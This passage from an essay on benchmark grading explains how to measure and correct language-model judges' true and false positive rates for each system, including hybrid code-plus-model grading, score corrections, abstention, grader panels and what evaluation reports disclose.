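A common compromise is to let code grade every answer and send only the mismatches to a language model. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about three points over code alone and kept precision above 98%. The model's task is harder than those figures suggest, because the code has already accepted the easy matches. Among the remaining answers, one small reasoning model accepted 59% of the correct ones, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct.

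To see how the compromise limits bias, let c be the share of a system's correct answers that the code accepts, and assume the code accepts no wrong ones. Then:

combined TPR = c + (1 − c) × language model's TPR on the remaining answers

combined FPR = language model's FPR

Suppose the code accepts 86% of correct answers from both systems. The language model then checks the remaining correct answers and accepts 95% of A's and 85% of B's. Together, they accept 99.3% of A's correct answers and 97.9% of B's, so the language model's ten-point bias shrinks to 1.4 points.

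The compromise doesn't reduce leniency toward wrong answers, because every wrong answer still reaches the language model. Pombal and colleagues measured self-preference in this kind of error on IFEval and LiveCodeBench, and their results suggest that protection against it may matter most.

Developers could reduce this problem by giving the code three verdicts: match, mismatch and undecided. If the reference is "12 seconds" and the system's final answer is "59 seconds", a program can read both numbers and reject the answer. The model would then grade only the cases that the code's rules don't cover. Developers could also require both the code and the model to accept an answer, as in the last row of the number-tracing table, but then any good answer the code fails to accept would get no credit.

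The amount of work left for the language model varies widely. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark based on textbooks, used the compromise to grade 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B. The code accepted 739, and a DeepSeek model accepted 1,753 of the remaining 5,981. Code alone would have given Qwen a score of 11%, but the two graders together gave it 37%. Publishing both scores for every system would show how much of a lead depends on the language model's verdicts. If one system leads only after the language model has graded the mismatches, people should read a sample of the answers it accepted, because the code may have missed that system's correct answers or the language model may have accepted wrong ones.

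## When ground-truth matching is defensible, and how to test it

A developer has to decide whether to grade by matching before deciding whether code, a language model or both will do the matching. Matching against ground truth is defensible under six conditions, each of which an evaluator can check.

### Six conditions

1. **Someone fixed the reference before seeing any outputs.** A person who writes the key afterwards can shape it around one system's answers, even without meaning to. Later corrections are fine if the evaluator regrades every system and publishes the change.
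2. **Independent experts would give the same reference.** Otherwise the score partly measures whether a system shares the key writer's opinion. To test this, two or three experts can answer a sample of the questions without seeing the key.
3. **The reference covers what the score claims to measure.** A key of final answers can support a claim that a system is accurate, but not that its reasoning is sound.
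4. **A careful non-specialist could do the matching.** If it takes expertise to see that two formulas or legal terms are equivalent, the checker has to rely on its parametric knowledge, and the reference gives less protection against its mistakes.
5. **The evaluator has measured the grader's TPR and FPR for each system.** A good average can hide differences that are large enough to reverse a ranking.
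6. **The grader is unrelated to the systems, or the evaluator has shown that it doesn't favor its relatives.** Precise error rates for each system would reveal favoritism, but most human-graded samples are too small for that, so an unrelated grader is a sensible precaution.

### Four cases

The evaluator can measure error rates and choose an unrelated grader for any task. The other conditions depend on what the systems have to write.

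| | Short factual answer | Long research report | Medical conversation | Legal opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fixed in advance | Easy | Easy for listed facts | Easy for listed facts | Possible for foreseeable solutions |
| Experts would agree | Usually | On most single facts | On some facts, less on the best reply | On the text of the law, often not on the result |
| Reference covers the claim | Yes, for factual accuracy | No, for overall quality | No, for overall quality | No, because reasoning counts |
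| Non-specialist could match | Usually | Usually | Sometimes | Rarely |
| **Suitable design** | Checker, or code for numbers | Split score | Split score with a safety gate | Rubric and a human examiner |

A question about the length of the Wright brothers' first flight meets all four conditions in the table. A question like the one about the rarest noble gas doesn't, because experts disagree about what it means. The evaluator should reword it, accept both answers or drop it.

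For a research report, a checklist can support the claim that one agent found more of the recorded facts than another, but not that it writes better reports. To assess both, a checker can mark the listed facts while a judge separately rates qualities such as clarity and relevance. Someone should also verify a sample of the report's statements against its sources, since a checklist doesn't catch false statements about anything it omits. The evaluator should publish these results separately, because the weights used to combine them could decide the winner.

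In a medical conversation, some facts matter too much to average with tone in a single score. A safety gate fails any reply that gives a dangerous dose or omits urgent advice, however kind it is, and a judge then grades the remaining replies with a rubric written by physicians. Even checking the facts can require specialist knowledge, for example that acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug.

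Physicians may also reasonably disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, which makes it harder to validate the judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compared ways of choosing a judge across 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models. When human raters had to pick a single verdict, standard methods selected judges that performed as much as 30% worse than those chosen using multi-label ratings, which let a rater mark more than one verdict as reasonable.

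Matching is hardest to defend for a legal opinion. A task-specific rubric like the one Nagl proposes suits it better, with an examiner making the final decision. Matching still has a small role in checking citations, since a program can look up whether each cited article exists. This would have caught the invented articles in the Polish exam.

### Measuring error rates for each system

An evaluator can measure the grader's error rates in four steps:

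1. Draw a random sample of outputs from every system, on the same questions. Choosing only doubtful outputs would make the grader look worse than it is.
2. Hide the systems' names and the grader's verdicts, and have at least two people mark each output correct or incorrect. They should separately record whether it matches the reference, which distinguishes a wrong key from a bad match.
3. Calculate the TPR and FPR for each system.
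4. Calculate the difference between the systems' rates, with a 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the sample contains 200 wrong answers from each of two systems, and the grader accepts 10 of A's and 20 of B's. The FPRs are 5% and 10%, and the difference is:

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 200) = 0.05 ± 0.051

The grader accepted twice as many of B's mistakes, but the interval runs from −0.1 to 10.1 points, so chance could explain the difference. The evaluator can't conclude that the rates are equal either, because the interval also includes a difference of ten points.

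To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the evaluator needs this many wrong answers from each system:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [FPR_A × (1 − FPR_A) + FPR_B × (1 − FPR_B)] / (FPR_A − FPR_B)²

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The figure of about 430 for FPRs of 5% and 10% comes from this formula:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

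The table gives the numbers for three five-point differences. People have to grade many more outputs than n, because they don't know in advance which ones are wrong.

| FPRs | Wrong answers needed per system | Outputs to grade if the system is right 60% of the time | Outputs to grade if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 6% | 210 | 520 | 2,080 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 1,080 | 4,310 |
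| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 2,720 | 10,900 |

Few evaluators can afford 4,310 human grades per system, but with such accurate systems they rarely need them. When two systems have the same true accuracy p, the unearned lead from both kinds of error is:

unearned lead = p × (TPR_B − TPR_A) + (1 − p) × (FPR_B − FPR_A)

If both systems are right 90% of the time, a five-point difference in FPR changes the gap between their scores by only half a point, while the same difference in TPR changes it by 4.5 points. An evaluator comparing strong systems should therefore look first for differences in TPR. About 480 outputs from each system would be enough to detect a difference between TPRs of 95% and 90%.

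Large leads also take fewer human grades to check. If two systems are both right 60% of the time, their FPRs would have to differ by 25 points to create a ten-point lead. Grading about 40 wrong answers from each system would usually be enough to detect a difference that large, such as an FPR of 5% for one and 30% for the other.

### Correcting a score

The correction that Lee and colleagues recommend is:

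true share correct = (reported score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Take again the two systems that scored 58% and 61.25% because the grader was more lenient with B. Its TPR and FPR were 90% and 10% for A, and 95% and 20% for B. Correcting each score with that system's own rates gives:

A: (0.58 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60

B: (0.6125 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.55

These are the true accuracies, so A is back in front. If the evaluator instead pools the two systems' rates, giving a TPR of 92.5% and an FPR of 15%, the result is:

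A: (0.58 − 0.15) / (0.925 − 0.15) = 0.555

B: (0.6125 − 0.15) / (0.925 − 0.15) = 0.597

B stays ahead, and its lead grows from 3.3 points to 4.2. A pooled correction subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same number, so it can't change which system is ahead if the grader is better than chance. It only widens the gap, including any part the grader created, and it widens the gap more when the grader is worse.

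This is how Fiedler got a confident result in the wrong direction. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The pooled correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. Correcting each system separately put them almost level. But the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

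Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR is the same for both systems before pooling, but warns that this check isn't sufficient. Suppose TPR is 90% and FPR is 10% for system A, while TPR is 95% and FPR is 15% for system B. The difference is 80 points for both, but B scores five points higher than A whenever they are equally accurate. Evaluators therefore need to compare TPR and FPR separately across the systems.

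Correction also makes a score less precise. Suppose A's 58% comes from 1,000 outputs, and the evaluator estimated the grader's error rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect ones. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the margin of error grows from about 3 points for the raw score to 6.5 for the corrected one. Removing a two-point error from a single score doesn't justify that loss of precision, but correction may be worthwhile when the grader treats two systems differently. To reduce the margin, Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten correct and ten incorrect outputs first, then more of whichever kind adds more uncertainty.

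The method that worked best for Fiedler, PPI++, starts from the human grades instead:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (grader's average on the other outputs − grader's average on the sample)

Both averages come from the same system. When the grader is poor, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

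### Making a small human sample go further

Two other methods are meant to get more from limited human grading. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (*Beyond Consensus*, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judge one another's feedback. People labeled the comments from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

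The researchers used regression to estimate how often each model's comments were valid, along with each judge's TPR and FPR. Each of the 14 judges scored all 14 models, giving 196 scores to estimate 42 unknowns. The regression fits values that best reproduce the scores under the score formula above, and the human labels keep the estimates close to the known values. Without any labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five models, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points.

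That last figure is less impressive than it looks because five of the six models had between 92.8% and 95.4% valid comments. Predicting each model's figure from the mean of the other five would have missed by only 2.3 points on average. More importantly, the regression assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every system, so it can't test whether a judge is fair. It is more useful for estimating a new system's accuracy after the evaluator has shown that the rates are stable.

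*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates one system at a time. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, combines a small set of outputs graded by both people and a language model with a large set graded only by the model. It finds the accuracy, TPR and FPR that make all the grades most probable, considering only error rates that are plausible given the human-graded sample.

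For example, if the grader accepted 4 of 40 wrong answers in the sample, the method restricts the FPR to between about 6.5% and 17.7%. This range is a 75% credible interval, so it will sometimes exclude the true rate. Shen and colleagues accept the small bias this causes in return for estimates that vary less. Their mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. When they grouped outputs by the grader's confidence and estimated separate rates for each group, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative, and the gains were largest when human labels were scarce. An evaluator comparing systems would still need a human-graded sample from each.

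### Whether a grader can replace a person

Evaluators often report how frequently a grader agrees with people, but this figure can be misleading when most outputs are correct. In the programming study, only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would agree with people about 92.5% of the time. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and rejected 25% of the invalid ones would agree slightly less often, 91% of the time, and its Cohen's kappa would be only 0.24. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments and concluded that raw agreement systematically overstates how well judges tell good outputs from bad.

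Even with kappa, the evaluator must decide how much agreement is enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses human disagreement as the benchmark. At least three people and the language model label the same 50 to 100 examples. The evaluator leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model's labels or that person's labels are closer to those of the remaining people. The model passes if it does at least as well as enough of the people, after an allowance for its lower cost. Nagl and colleagues used this approach to compare LLM judges with five reviewers of legal opinions.

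Calderon and colleagues tested six models with four prompting techniques. On nine of ten datasets, at least one model passed with some technique. This count is generous because the best of up to 24 combinations can pass partly through luck. A developer who tries many prompts should check that the best one also passes on new examples.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the method to data in which different people labeled different items. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and checks whether the labels still agree as well as before. About 100 items were often sufficient for the test, and models passed in about half of the real-world setups.

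A hundred items are too few to show whether a grader treats systems alike. If ten systems contributed ten outputs each, a grader could be lenient toward one of them and still pass the test easily. These tests can justify using a language model in place of some human graders, but comparing systems also requires the grader's error rates on each system.

### Letting the grader abstain

A grader can also decline to give a verdict when it is unsure. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, developed a method for judging factual answers without a reference:

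1. The judge gives a verdict from its parametric knowledge, and the software measures its uncertainty.
2. If the uncertainty is too high, the software searches the web, and the judge tries again with the results.
3. If it is still too uncertain, the judge abstains and leaves the answer for a person.

The evaluator sets the two uncertainty limits using answers with known grades, aiming to keep the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a chosen level, usually with 95% confidence. Small samples provide weak evidence, so to show an error rate below 5%, for example, the judge would need to give 59 correct verdicts in a row. With an error limit of 20%, Qwen3-14B could grade about 45% of answers to TriviaQA questions without searching.

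The guarantee holds for limits chosen in advance. Trying many pairs of limits on the same data weakens it, so Badshah and colleagues also report a more conservative version that accounts for this. They obtained the known grades by comparing answers with references, in one setup using a language model as a checker. The guarantee for the judge therefore depends on the quality of the references and the matching.

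It also covers the average over all answers, not each system. A judge with an overall error rate of 5% could be wrong on 2% of system A's answers and 8% of system B's. Abstention can also distort a comparison if the judge abstains on more of one system's wrong answers and the evaluator leaves them out of the score. People should grade all the answers the judge abstains on, or at least a random sample of them from each system.

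A checker could abstain in the same way when it suspects that the reference is wrong, instead of silently overriding it.

### Panels of graders

Using graders from several model families can reduce the effect of self-preference. Suppose three graders decide by majority vote. Each accepts 5% of wrong answers from unrelated systems, but one accepts 15% of wrong answers from its own family. If their mistakes were independent, the majority would accept 1.7% of wrong answers from that family and 0.7% from unrelated systems, so the bias would shrink from ten percentage points to about one.

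However, graders often make the same mistakes. In the programming study, more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them. A majority vote rejected only 19% of the invalid comments. Allowing any four judges to veto a comment raised this to 31%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, because three similar models provide closer to one opinion than three.

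It is better to choose a panel of graders unrelated to every system, or to keep the same panel throughout and measure its error rates for each system, than to remove a grader whenever it would grade a related model. Removing graders prevents direct favoritism, but different panels then grade different systems, and some panels will be stricter than others.

A panel may also be unnecessary. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in recent studies a simple grader with a rubric did as well as more complex methods or better. Evaluators can check whether they need a panel by comparing it with its best single member on the human-graded sample.

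### Google's guidance on auditing judges

In October 2026, Google published a three-part method for auditing LLM judges, as Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The article doesn't give the title of Google's document. By its account, Google recommends the following:

- **Test stability.** Give the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large variation suggests that the rubric is ambiguous.
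- **Compare the judge with human experts.** Use measures that correct for chance agreement, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most outputs are good.
- **Use several judges.** Have separate judges score separate criteria, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Also run at least two different models on the same output and compare their scores.

*Build an expert judge*, a page in Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, similarly tells developers to revise the rubric until their human experts agree on which cases pass. It warns, "Your judge cannot be more aligned than the humans who built it."

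These are sensible checks, and separating the criteria is close to the split score described above. But a judge can be stable and still favor one system, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. The guidance, as Lagonsin describes it, also includes a warning that judges may overrate models from their own family, but none of its three parts involves measuring error rates separately for each system, so an evaluator who wants to rank systems needs to add that step.

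### What an evaluation report should disclose

Fiedler's checklist for reporting covers the statistics. Together with the problems in answer keys and grading prompts, it suggests that a report comparing systems should disclose:

- what the score claims to measure, and what the grader doesn't assess
- who or what wrote the answer key or rubric, when they finished it, how experts checked it and what has changed since
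- the grader's exact version, full prompt and settings, and whether it belongs to the same family as any system or as the model that drafted the key
- how many outputs people graded from each system, how they chose them, whether the graders saw the reference and how often they agreed
- the TPR and FPR for each system, and the differences between systems, with confidence intervals
- the raw and corrected scores, the correction method and whether it used separate error rates for each system
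- what sources of chance the intervals cover, such as the choice of questions, the human sample and repeated runs of the grader
- how many verdicts were missing, unreadable or abstentions for each system, and how the evaluator counted them
- the outputs and individual verdicts, so that others can regrade them, or the reason for keeping them private

Unreadable verdicts belong on the list. In the programming study, 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unreadable, and recovering most of them reduced the majority vote's largest error from 14.8 points to 4.8.

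If the error rates are high or differ between systems, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favorable result. A developer might then report that two systems are too close to rank, or that one is better at recalling the listed facts but not necessarily better overall.
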